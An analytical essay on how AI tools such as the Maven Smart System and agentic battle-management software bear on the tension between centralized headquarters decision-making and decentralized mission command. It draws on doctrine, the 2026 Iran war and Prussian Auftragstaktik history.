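# Centralized AI Analysis and Decentralized Command in Military Decisions

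## How military decisions are made and where AI enters

Armed forces make decisions through a hierarchy, with several levels of headquarters between the commander of a campaign and a soldier under fire. Each level has a commander who is responsible for it and a staff that gathers information and prepares orders. Militaries have long debated how much each level should decide for itself. Under most Western doctrine, a superior should state the purpose of a task and leave the method to the subordinate, who is closer to events and often understands them better. Software that analyzes sensor feeds from a whole theater of war and proposes responses casts doubt on that reasoning, because a distant headquarters may now see more than the captain on the spot, or at least see it sooner.

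Such software is on its way into service. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes the speed the developers are aiming for and persistent worries about how to govern software agents. The US Army is also building a new command system and gave nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million for it in October 2026, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). The Army's leaders explain the hurry in *How the Army Fights* (U.S. Army, 2026), arguing that constant observation and deadlier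 weapons leave less time to decide.

### Command, control and the decision loop

"Command and control" covers two functions. Command is the authority to direct forces, together with responsibility for what they do. Under the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), command belongs to an individual, not a headquarters, and a commander who delegates authority to a subordinate keeps the responsibility. Control means monitoring what the forces do and adjusting it, which involves collecting reports, tracking units, passing on orders, and noticing departures from the plan. Staffs do much of this work.

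*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command from control by when each happens. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as the situation develops. The paper adds that the standard American definition does not specify who performs either function, so one can describe a machine taking over part of the work before settling whether doctrine allows it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) is more specific about command, which it calls "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity".

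The usual model of a single decision is the decision loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised the best-known version to explain how fighter pilots win, and named it after its four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). A pilot sees something, works out what it means, picks a response and carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster and more coherently gains the advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. Orientation is the most important step in the theory, because observation only supplies data, and turning data into a judgment takes training, experience and habits of thought.

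### One decision, followed through

Suppose shells begin to land near an infantry company, a unit of a hundred or more soldiers. A radar tracks the shells back to a wood 15 kilometers away, beyond the reach of the company's own weapons. The company belongs, through a battalion and a brigade, to a division of ten thousand soldiers or more, which the U.S. Army has restored as its principal tactical level. Above the division, with further levels between, sits the theater headquarters, which runs the war across a whole region. Somebody has to decide whether to strike the wood. A simplified division of the work looks like this, though armies differ in the details:

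| Step | Company | Division | Theater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Reports where the shells fall and what its soldiers can see | Runs the radar and sends a drone over the wood | Supplies satellite images and intercepted signals |
| Orient | Works out whether it can stay where it is | Judges whether the wood holds guns, decoys or nothing any more, and whether civilians are near | Judges whether the guns are part of a larger enemy build-up |
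| Decide | Asks for a strike; chooses whether to dig in, move or press on | Approves the strike and picks the weapon | Sets rules and priorities beforehand; decides itself if the strike needs scarce missiles or carries political risk |
| Act | Moves, and reports whether the shelling stops | Fires, then checks the damage by drone | Sends aircraft or missiles if the division cannot reach |

Even this small case contains three interdependent loops running at different speeds. Richard and colleagues point out that Boyd's model traces the steps of only one decision-maker and omits who may authorize what, how the levels of command interact and how information moves between them. Most of the dispute over AI and command concerns these omissions, so the model is useful here mainly for showing where the software enters the decision process.

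At the first step, AI sorts the material from drones, satellites and radars, which is far more than analysts can look at. Pattern-recognition software filters it, flags anomalies and classifies what it finds. In the example of the wood, the software might pick out the forty seconds of a six-hour drone video that show fresh vehicle tracks. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes different uses for these tools at each level. Near the front, they recognize targets in real time, often inside a drone or a weapon's fire-control system. Higher headquarters use them to forecast enemy movements and allocate forces. At the strategic level, speed matters less than finding patterns across political, economic and military signs.

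The next step is fusion, which involves both observing and orienting. It combines reports from many sources into one short and complete account, which staffs usually display as a shared map called the common operational picture. Here the software might match the radar's fix on the wood with a heat signature and a burst of radio traffic, and mark the spot as a probable battery of four guns. It can also suggest what the battery will do next. Both outputs depend on models that developers trained on past data, and according to the article, they can narrow a commander's reading of the situation and the range of options that come to mind. NATO doctrine also cautions that a large amount of badly managed information can leave a commander understanding less.

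At the decision step, software ranks targets and drafts courses of action, which are plans that specify which forces do what, when and by which route. Maven, the American military's targeting system, is the best-known example of software that ranks targets. In the case of the wood, a planning tool might present the options of firing the division's guns at once, sending an attack drone in ten minutes, or holding off and watching until the ammunition trucks arrive, with an estimate of the risk and shells used for each. Most armies class such tools as decision-support systems because a person formally makes the choice. The distinction between supporting a decision and making it weakens when the person has twenty seconds and no other source of information.

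At the last step, the software carries out the action itself. Some drones can find their way to a target after jamming has cut the link to their operator, and automated defenses can respond within milliseconds, faster than any human crew.

### Mission command and detailed command

Mission command is the doctrine in which a superior states the purpose and the desired result, and the subordinate chooses how to achieve it. It comes from Auftragstaktik, the practice of the Prussian and later the German army. Under the opposite approach, detailed command, the superior prescribes how to do the task; the article on the loop gives Russia's army as the standing example. Under detailed command, an order to the shelled company would specify the withdrawal route, the exact start time and the place to dig in. Under mission command, the order might require the company to keep a crossroads open until dusk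 so that the brigade can pass. The company commander could then withdraw from the shellfire without asking permission, as long as the company still covered the crossroads.

The U.S. Army grounds its preference in a claim about knowledge. No one person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them. Its manual names seven principles that make delegation workable:

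- Competence: leaders and units must be able to do their jobs, and how far a commander can delegate depends on it.
- Mutual trust: superiors and subordinates rely on each other, usually because they have trained or fought together.
- Shared understanding: all levels see the situation and the purpose in broadly the same way, even if they would solve the problem differently.
- Commander's intent: a short statement of the purpose and the end state, which soldiers two levels down should be able to remember.
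- Mission orders: orders that set out the results to attain and leave out the method.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act on their own within the intent. The manual makes this a duty. A leader in doubt whether to ask first or seize a passing chance should act, if the intent allows it.
- Risk acceptance: commanders weigh risks and take some of them, since waiting for perfect intelligence can be the more dangerous choice.

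The Army appears not to have replaced this 2019 edition, although it updated its main operations manual, FM 3-0, in March 2025. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025), co-written by a serving general and published that month, still used the same seven principles. The 2019 edition also limited the term "mission command" to the Army's approach to command and control, which is now the name for the general activity. From 2012 the Army had used "mission command" for the philosophy, a staff function and the equipment, and in practice the term often meant no more than command and control. The revision drew on lessons learned since 2012, according to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019).

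Mission command still allows tight control. The manual lists ten considerations for setting the level of control, including risk, the rules of engagement, the units' training and how closely they must coordinate. A single operation can involve both tight and loose control. For example, landing troops by helicopter under fire requires an exact timetable, but the plan for their ground fight needs much less detail.

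### What "decentralized execution" delegates

NATO summarizes all this in a slogan, which has changed. *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), from which the alliance derives the rest of its doctrine, calls for "centralized intent and decentralized execution" under mission command. The 2025 operations doctrine combines decentralized execution with "centralized planning", which includes giving guidance and intent. Intent takes up a paragraph, while a plan can run to hundreds of pages and settle nearly everything that a subordinate might have decided.

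The phrase can mean that headquarters decides and units carry out the decision, or, more broadly, that headquarters says what it wants and units decide how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that NATO's wording invites the narrower reading, which makes mission command an empty idea because execution is decentralized in the Russian army too. Even Jensen and Kwon, who favor mission command, loosely describe mission-type orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution".

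The NATO texts as a whole lean toward the broad reading of decentralized execution. The 2022 doctrine has subordinates decide where to make their main effort and what risks to take, and the 2025 doctrine tells them to "decide and act" within the commander's intent. But the 2025 text also calls for decentralizing "authority for execution", which could be read either way. The U.S. Army manual avoids this ambiguity by defining decentralized execution as the delegation of decision-making authority, and the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* likewise ties the term to delegated authority.

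This ambiguity matters more once AI can write the plan. If mission command delegates only execution, an AI system at division headquarters could draft a minute-by-minute plan for every platoon without violating doctrine, since the platoons would still carry it out. If mission command also delegates planning, the same system would eliminate the freedom the doctrine exists to protect, which is that of subordinates to decide how to accomplish their mission.

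### Where the decision is made, and who makes it

Arguments about military AI often confuse where a decision is made with whether a person or a machine makes it. A decision can be made at headquarters or at the edge, among the units, vehicles and people in contact with the enemy. Either a person or a machine can decide in each place, so there are four possible combinations.

A person at headquarters decides when an army crosses a defended river. The engineering work, artillery fire, smoke and assault have to happen in sequence within a short time. The U.S. Army lists such crossings, breaches of fortified lines and air assaults among the operations that may need more centralized control.

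The manual's example of people acting on their own at the edge is the American paratroopers who jumped into Sicily on the night of July 9, 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 of them far from their drop zones. Without direction from above, small groups cut telephone lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever enemy they met. The most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. The manual uses the story to illustrate a principle, so it doesn't show how often such initiative succeeds.

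Examples of machines making decisions at headquarters are harder to find in the open record. Richard and colleagues describe illustrative scenarios, without claiming that any force has fielded such a system. In one, an agent that maintains the common picture for a group of warships chooses on its own which ships and aircraft to query. In another, a system that links strategic, operational and tactical headquarters changes priorities and reassigns resources before any of them asks. Neither system fires a weapon, but their choices determine what the commander will know and which units go without drones.

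AI can operate on the battlefield itself in loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack. The more autonomous kinds can complete the attack without a further order. A division could send one over the wood with instructions to hit any howitzer it recognizes there. The decision to attack is then spread across several places. The drone makes the final match between image and target above the wood, but a headquarters chose the area and the kind of target, and engineers far away trained the model that distinguishes a howitzer from a truck.

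Whether a human or a machine makes a decision is a separate question from where it is made. Requiring a human to approve every strike settles only the first. If that human is a general 300 kilometers away, the company commander has lost the decision just as surely as if a machine had made it. Giving AI tools to frontline units doesn't give junior leaders more freedom if the tools only deliver a plan made elsewhere. Richard and colleagues argue that fielding agents changes who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what all at once, often without the organization explicitly deciding to change any of them.

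## The case for analysis and decision at headquarters

Military leaders wanted to run battles from one well-informed headquarters long before software made that look practical. The modern version of the idea grew out of network-centric warfare, the late-1990s doctrine that linking all sensors and units would bring shared awareness and faster, better decisions. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, set out the doctrine in a 1998 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. They had watched American companies reorganize around computer networks and expected the armed forces to follow. Cebrowski and Garstka thought a ship or tank would then matter more for its connections to the network than for its own radar and guns.

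### From shared awareness to speed

The Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a Pentagon booklet with a foreword by Cebrowski, reduces the theory to a chain of four claims. A well-networked force shares information better. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common view of the situation. Units with a common view can cooperate without waiting for orders, and their commanders can decide faster. Together, these changes make the force dramatically more effective. The booklet calls the chain a "working hypothesis", although the foreword treats the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq as encouraging evidence for it.

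*Network Centric Warfare*, by Garstka, David Alberts and Frederick Stein, illustrates the mechanism with an Apache helicopter that detects a column of tanks. If the crew can immediately send exact positions to an artillery battery, the helicopter and the guns can hit the column together. If the data arrive late, they may only help other aircraft find the tanks again. The book's basic measure is speed of command, the time between a change in the situation and the orders responding to it. The book reports that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s, Vice Admiral Clemins and his subordinates used email, shared graphics and video conferences to coordinate two carrier groups, and cut their planning time from days to hours.

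These writers expected units to make more of the decisions, and none concluded that headquarters should take over. Cebrowski wrote in his foreword, "As information moves down echelon, so does decision making." Well-informed units would need fewer instructions, so commanders could shorten their orders to a broad intent, delegate responsibility and spend their own time anticipating problems. Units would coordinate directly with one another, which the theorists called self-synchronization.

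But a network carries orders as easily as information, and other officers saw it as a way to direct the whole force from the top. The book describes one such system, the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which merges the radar tracks of many ships and aircraft and can give one air-defense commander control of every connected weapon. Because the commander may not have time to match all the interceptors to targets, the system also has a mode that does this automatically.

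The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* calls the general approach "synchronization warfare" and compares it to a computer that sets the temperature of every room in a building from the penthouse. The comparison is meant as criticism, but a supporter of centralization could accept most of it. They could argue that a commander who can see the whole field is best placed to say what to do and when, and that units following one plan won't get in each other's way.

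Air forces had reached a similar view long before anyone wrote about networks. Aircraft can cross much of a theater in an hour or two, so a single commander who controls them all can mass them where they matter most. That advantage disappears if each general on the ground keeps some of them overhead. The U.S. War Department wrote centralized control of air power into doctrine in July 1943, after the fighting in Tunisia, and today the staff of a combined air operations center plans missions for an entire theater. One critic within the U.S. Air Force, Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Roman, argued early in the network debate that centralized habits of command were keeping the military, and the Air Force in particular, from benefiting from new information technology.

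### Matching weapons and sharing out the scarce ones

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar 900 kilometers away. A cruise missile from a ship needs about an hour to get there, while a ballistic missile from a land battery needs less than ten minutes. A cyber unit can blind the air defenses around the radar, but expects the enemy's technicians to restore them within a quarter of an hour. The ship therefore has to fire well before the cyber attack begins, and the battery has to fire at about the time it starts. None of the three units commands the others, and each may know little about what the others can do. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, argues in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* that long-range missiles and cyber attacks can converge on a target from thousands of miles apart, but that coordinating them "has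 to be done at a higher level". He expects a mix of centralized and decentralized command, since two soldiers with a drone can also do a lot of damage.

AI strengthens this argument because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than a staff can work through them. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move too fast for unaided human thought. Software can compare the combinations, but only with data on all the forces involved, and those data normally come together at a high headquarters.

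Another argument for deciding at headquarters is that it can allocate scarce weapons across units. Suppose two divisions hold ten long-range missiles each, and every missile destroys one target. The eastern division has four targets worth a missile, and the western division has twenty-five. If each division fires only its own missiles, they destroy fourteen targets and leave six missiles unused. A single allocator with all twenty missiles destroys twenty targets. The gain comes entirely from the mismatch between where the missiles are and where the targets are, and it assumes that headquarters can tell which requests justify a missile. Central allocation adds much less when weapons are plentiful, such as when every company has dozens of cheap drones.

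The Iran war of 2026 showed how quickly scarcity can become the main concern. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, asked in September whether American supply chains could sustain the war's rate of strikes for months or years. Stanley wants to link battlefield data to logistics, procurement and early suppliers to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. A battalion commander has no use for most of that information and no authority to act on it.

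### Concentrating computers and experts

Large AI models run on many processors. According to Breaking Defense, one warehouse full of servers can run models too powerful for any single user's machine and make the best use of scarce technical talent. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centers. He called secure computing very expensive and one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. The department has asked Congress to pay for data centers that the government would own and contractors would operate. The plan also includes computing in containers for troops at the edge, so it isn't purely central.

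Skilled people are hard to spread out too. In April 2026 the Army opened a Data Operations Center, whose staff find the authoritative source for data, set up a secure connection and route the data to whoever needs it. Officials call the center a "9-1-1 for data" in the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026). Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directs the task force setting it up, wants the center to take this work off the divisions. It started with a 180-day pilot, so the Army was still working out how much of the work one center can handle.

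Concentration can leave a military dependent on one supplier, as the Pentagon discovered early in 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and that Claude supplied all of Maven's language abilities. Then Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, but found that it could not quickly switch to another model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised not to repeat the mistake.

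The savings support centralizing analysis more than centralizing decisions, because a division can send its questions to a model in a distant data center and still decide for itself what to do with the answers. The case for also making decisions at headquarters has to rest on the arguments about matching and allocation, or on the one about political control.

### Escalation and legal review

A captain who sees an enemy missile launcher can judge whether the company's weapons will destroy it, but probably doesn't know that diplomats are a day away from a ceasefire, or that advisers from a nuclear-armed country are sleeping in the next building. Political leaders answer for the consequences of such a strike, so they want the decision to go to someone who knows these things. Annett argues that requiring a person to approve a machine's action gives legal clarity and control over escalation at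 the moments that commit a country to a course of action. But she wants human influence spread across the whole process rather than concentrated in one place, with the degree of control depending on the tempo and the risk of escalation.

There is also a legal argument for deciding at headquarters. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and Britain and several other NATO members measure that advantage against the attack as a whole rather than its separate parts. An officer who sees only one part can't easily make that judgment. Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm also work on headquarters staffs rather than in infantry companies.

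Supporters of centralized decisions have in mind cases like NATO's bombing campaign in Bosnia in August and September 1995. According to *Network Centric Warfare*, planners selected, checked and rechecked more than 338 aim points in 48 complexes to virtually eliminate the risk to civilians. Aircrews successfully attacked over 97 percent of the targets, and the alliance lost one aircraft. But this care depended on time. NATO spread the aim points over a campaign of weeks, while the software now on offer is meant to give headquarters the same kind of list much faster.

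### The Chinese debate

In China, political control of the military means party control, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. Kevin Pollpeter, a researcher at the American institute CNA, told Breaking Defense that Xi Jinping has if anything strengthened the role of the political commissars, the party's officers within the military. Pollpeter finds that Chinese writing on military AI often describes it as a kind of chief of staff. The system would sit in a command post, take parameters from the commander and generate options, and the commander would choose among them.

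This picture fits a centralized army, which not all Chinese theorists want. According to Pollpeter, those who write about "informatization", the spread of networks and data through the force, strongly favor pushing authority down to the lowest levels. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND has found writers who expect AI to help frontline commanders decide for themselves, but he thinks it is too early to tell whether the leadership is listening to them.

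The PLA's low opinion of its own officers could lead it either to centralize or to delegate. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London cites the "Five Incapables", an official self-criticism which says that junior officers cannot operate amid uncertainty. Breaking Defense infers that leaders with so little trust in their subordinates will be reluctant to delegate. One could also argue that weak junior officers have the most to gain from an artificial chief of staff. Kaushal notes that such software could let a small forward command post plan complex operations without a large staff, which would weaken one of the main reasons for having a big headquarters. These are Western analysts' readings of a debate among theorists, and they are weak evidence of how Chinese commanders would behave in a war.

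### How Maven turns feeds into strikes

The Maven Smart System is the closest thing the centralizers have to a working model. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir supplies the platform. Public demonstrations and CSIS's account allow a fairly detailed reconstruction of what happens to a target:

1. Maven collects data feeds and puts them on one map. The version that US Central Command uses for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places.
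2. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite images for objects they have learned to recognize, and a yellow box appears around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
4. The staff moves the detection into a targeting workflow. In a demonstration that Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes, this took a "left click, right click, left click". The staff then narrows the list to lawful and valid targets and sets priorities.
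5. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them. The user can compare the time each would need, its distance from the target and its fuel.
6. The request goes through the chain of command for approval, and the order goes to the unit that will fire.
7. Drones or satellites look at the target again, and the staff records the damage.

Language models also let analysts question the system in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief says the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help interpret the enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

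Most of the time saved comes from tasks other than making decisions, such as gathering data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his people once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

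*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about twenty people, compared with more than two thousand for the 2003 cell. Army leaders hope eventually to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour.

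A cell of twenty people would also fit in a brigade, so the comparison weakens the argument that only a large headquarters has the staff for this work. A centralizer can still read it as proof that a headquarters will soon handle any number of targets. Meanwhile, access to Maven is spreading. Harper reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Many more people now see the same map, but that does not settle who may act on it.

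### Maven in the Iran war

Maven had its largest test after February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With its help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven, according to CSIS. By the thirty-eighth day the total had passed 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, reports the commanders' view of these figures. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had helped cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. The cockpit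 warnings are perhaps the better example of the value of central analysis, but they involve no central decision, since the crew can decide how to respond.

The day-one figure is harder to interpret because it reflects long preparation as well as fast software. An opening attack draws on target lists that staffs compile in peacetime and on forces that have had weeks to get into position. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a deadly strike on a school in Minab soon raised doubts about the whole approach.

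O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that commanders use AI systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is a particular problem for advocates of centralization, because a high headquarters mainly offers a picture of the entire war, which a faster supply of targets does not improve.

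### Staffs with better tools

Software like Maven mostly does staff work. Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, found the same when he studied how armed forces use AI. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he concludes that AI will not replace commanders or soldiers. Armed forces use it to understand the battlefield better by processing data at a scale and speed beyond human capacity. The book is based on interviews with 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli militaries and the technology companies that work with them, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*.

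Headquarters do much of the work in planning, targeting and cyber operations, the three uses of AI that King identifies. Algorithms need constant adjustment, so civilian technicians now work for the commander in operational headquarters, alongside the military staff. Probasco describes how soldiers at the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with the developers to fix it. An army can put engineers in a few dozen headquarters, but it could hardly put them in every company.

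King's evidence is good on what insiders were doing up to 2025, but weaker as a forecast, because he finished the book before the Iran war and before the Pentagon launched its network of AI agents. According to the University of Exeter's account of the book's launch, Simona Soare, who has run experiments and simulations with armed forces, suggested that AI might soon do more than assist with separate tasks and, by filtering the mass of data, could frame and perhaps even determine how a commander thinks.

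## The case for leaving decisions to leaders at the front

Supporters of delegation argue that a leader in contact with the enemy notices a change first and can respond before a report has gone up the chain and an order has come back down. Better sensors shorten this delay, but supporters doubt that they remove it, because the enemy is changing its plans too. Most of their evidence comes from the Prussian and later German army, which delegated earlier and more deliberately than its rivals. Historians dispute how closely that army followed its own manuals.

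### From Jena to Königgrätz

On October 14, 1806, Napoleon defeated a Prussian army at Jena. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) opens with the historian Robert Citino's account of the battle. Marshal Ney reached the field and, without orders, pushed his troops between two other French corps. The move was reckless, and his leading units outran their neighbors, who had to fight their way up to him. Meanwhile, a Prussian division halted in front of a village and formed its line within range of the French skirmishers.

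The Prussians' way of fighting suited smaller armies. Frederick the Great typically took 20,000 to 37,000 men into battle, few enough to direct from a hill. The mass armies that followed the French Revolution were too big for that. They had to spread out over many roads to move and find food, so their separate parts sometimes had to act on their own.

After the defeat, reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau created a General Staff and gave officers a higher education. Under the infantry regulations of 1812, skirmishers were mostly on their own and needed judgment as well as marksmanship. David Stahel (2025), in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, considers these reforms only a starting point for Auftragstaktik. Following the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, he dates its origin to December 1858, when Prince William, then regent, ordered generals to oppose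 premature interference in their subordinates' work, partly because such interference took the joy out of serving. Sonnenberger's own evidence fits the later date fairly well, since the regulations of 1847 had gone back to mechanical drill.

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the General Staff from 1857, had a practical reason to delegate. He couldn't supervise his armies closely because they marched by separate routes and came together only for the battle. In his 1869 instructions for the commanders of large units, he warned that situations change too quickly for long, detailed orders to succeed. He wanted orders to be shorter and more general at higher headquarters, with each level below adding the detail it needed. Moltke thought it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when nobody could give them, but he also thought officers usually did the most good by carrying out their superior's will.

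The battle of Königgrätz, on July 3, 1866, became the standard lesson. The night before, Moltke concluded that the Prussian First Army faced the whole Austrian army and could not win alone. It would have to hold the Austrians in place while the Second Army attacked their right flank. General von Bonin, a corps commander, received a letter allowing him to advance before his direct superior's orders arrived. He waited for the orders anyway, and his leading troops did not move until 9:30 a.m. General von Alvensleben marched his division toward the sound of the guns without waiting, and around noon he relieved Prussian units that were close to defeat. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

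The General Staff taught from such cases, including some that had gone badly. During the Danish war of 1864, Prince Friedrich Karl attacked the next day's objective early, at a river crossing that Moltke had already judged very difficult. The attack failed, and his troops suffered nearly 200 casualties, but the staff praised the prince's enterprising spirit in its history. Officers could conclude that nobody would hold a failed initiative against them. But the staff picked its examples to encourage initiative, so they are a poor guide to how often initiative succeeds, and the war of 1870 provided plenty of evidence against it.

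### Unplanned battles in 1870

Moltke meant to trap the French just inside their border. The Second Army would hold them in front while the First Army, under General Karl von Steinmetz, struck their flank and rear. Steinmetz instead attacked the French head-on at Spicheren, blocking the roads reserved for the Second Army and ruining the plan. Other commanders joined in on their own initiative. The Prussians won, but they lost about two men for every French casualty, whereas at Königgrätz the Austrians had lost four for every Prussian.

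Moltke responded by taking back some control. From then on, only the royal headquarters could assign or change the armies' roads. After August 11 it restricted the First and Second Armies while leaving the Third broad freedom, and it loosened control again once the French were in retreat. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. On August 18 he attacked too early near Gravelotte, which Sonnenberger calls an unnecessary slaughter of his own army.

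The record of junior officers is mixed. Stahel reports that relatively young officers often rescued their superiors from mistakes and did not wait long for orders when a neighboring unit needed help. But Nelsen (1987), in *Auftragstaktik*, writes that deadlier rifles and artillery forced the troops to spread out, which left captains and lieutenants making decisions that nobody had trained them for, often with disastrous results. The two accounts are compatible, because dispersal made junior officers independent whether or not they were ready. The army spent the next two decades trying to prepare them.

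### What the army asked for in return

The infantry drill regulations of 1888 made delegation official. A battalion commander gave his companies missions and left the method to them. He could step in only when an obvious mistake or misunderstanding threatened to take the battle in an unintended direction. Emperor William II warned in a signed foreword that he would retire officers who restricted this freedom.

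Many officers, the "normal-tacticians", still objected that an infantry attack under modern fire was too complex to improvise, and that troops needed uniform formations and strict control of their shooting. Otherwise, they feared, the army would be unable to mass men and firepower. According to Stahel, the supporters of Auftragstaktik won the argument only after the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, in time for the regulations of 1906.

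The 1906 regulations also made initiative a duty. If events had made an order obsolete, the subordinate had to disobey or change it, report this and take full responsibility. Leaders were to treat inaction as worse than choosing the wrong action. But officers were not to confuse independence with doing as they pleased.

Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, explains that a subordinate in today's German army may depart from the mission after a "fundamental change in the situation" if there is no time or no means to ask. The test is whether the superior would have given the same mission knowing how things would turn out. For example, if the brigade has already gone by another road, the company holding the crossroads for it no longer serves any purpose there. If the radio is also dead, the company commander should work out what the brigade needs next, do it, and report as soon as possible.

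Leaving decisions to subordinates only works if they and their superiors think alike, and the Germans spent a great deal of peacetime training for this. Nelsen describes superiors and subordinates working through tactical problems together on maps, sand tables and walks over the ground until each could predict what the other would do. Exercises had no approved solution. Instructors asked officers why they had chosen a plan and avoided humiliating them, because they believed an officer who lost self-confidence would stop taking responsibility. Everyone used the same precise terms, so orders could be short and were usually verbal. Commanders also stayed well forward, visited their subordinates often, and overruled them when their actions were clearly unsound.

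An army can't replace that preparation quickly. Nelsen notes that delegation declined during the First World War as casualties mounted and undertrained reserve officers took over. Forward command, which went along with Auftragstaktik, also exposed officers to danger. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the infantry brigades of the 20th Panzer Division reported losing half their officers.

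### Organizing to need less information

The historian Martin van Creveld made the best-known theoretical case for delegation in *Command in War* (1985). He describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own forces. An army that has less information than its task requires can either collect and process more, or reorganize itself and the task so that it needs less. Van Creveld argues that the second approach has worked better, and that commanders have usually made progress by working around the limits of their technology rather than by acquiring more advanced technology.

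Suppose a division attacks with three brigades. If they follow a single timetable, headquarters has to know where every brigade is at every stage, because a delay to one disrupts the other two. If the division commander instead gives each brigade its own sector, guns and reserve, and says where all three should be by nightfall, most delays remain local problems, and headquarters can lose contact for an hour without much harm. An army that organizes itself to need less information accepts some waste, because one brigade's guns may stand idle while its neighbor runs short, as in the earlier example of the two divisions with ten missiles each.

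Van Creveld's evidence comes from campaigns, including Jena, Königgrätz, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the American war in Vietnam. He could not vary the command system while holding everything else constant, so good training or a weak opponent may explain some of the successes. His book also long predates software that can summarize thousands of reports in seconds, which makes processing more information far easier. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that the volume of information was never the main problem. He expects the advantage to go to armies whose people and machines together turn data into understanding under uncertainty.

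A commander who goes without frequent reports needs something else to hold the force together. For John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, that was an agreement between superior and subordinate. *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about Boyd's ideas, quotes his description of a German mission as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees in return to leave wide freedom over the method.

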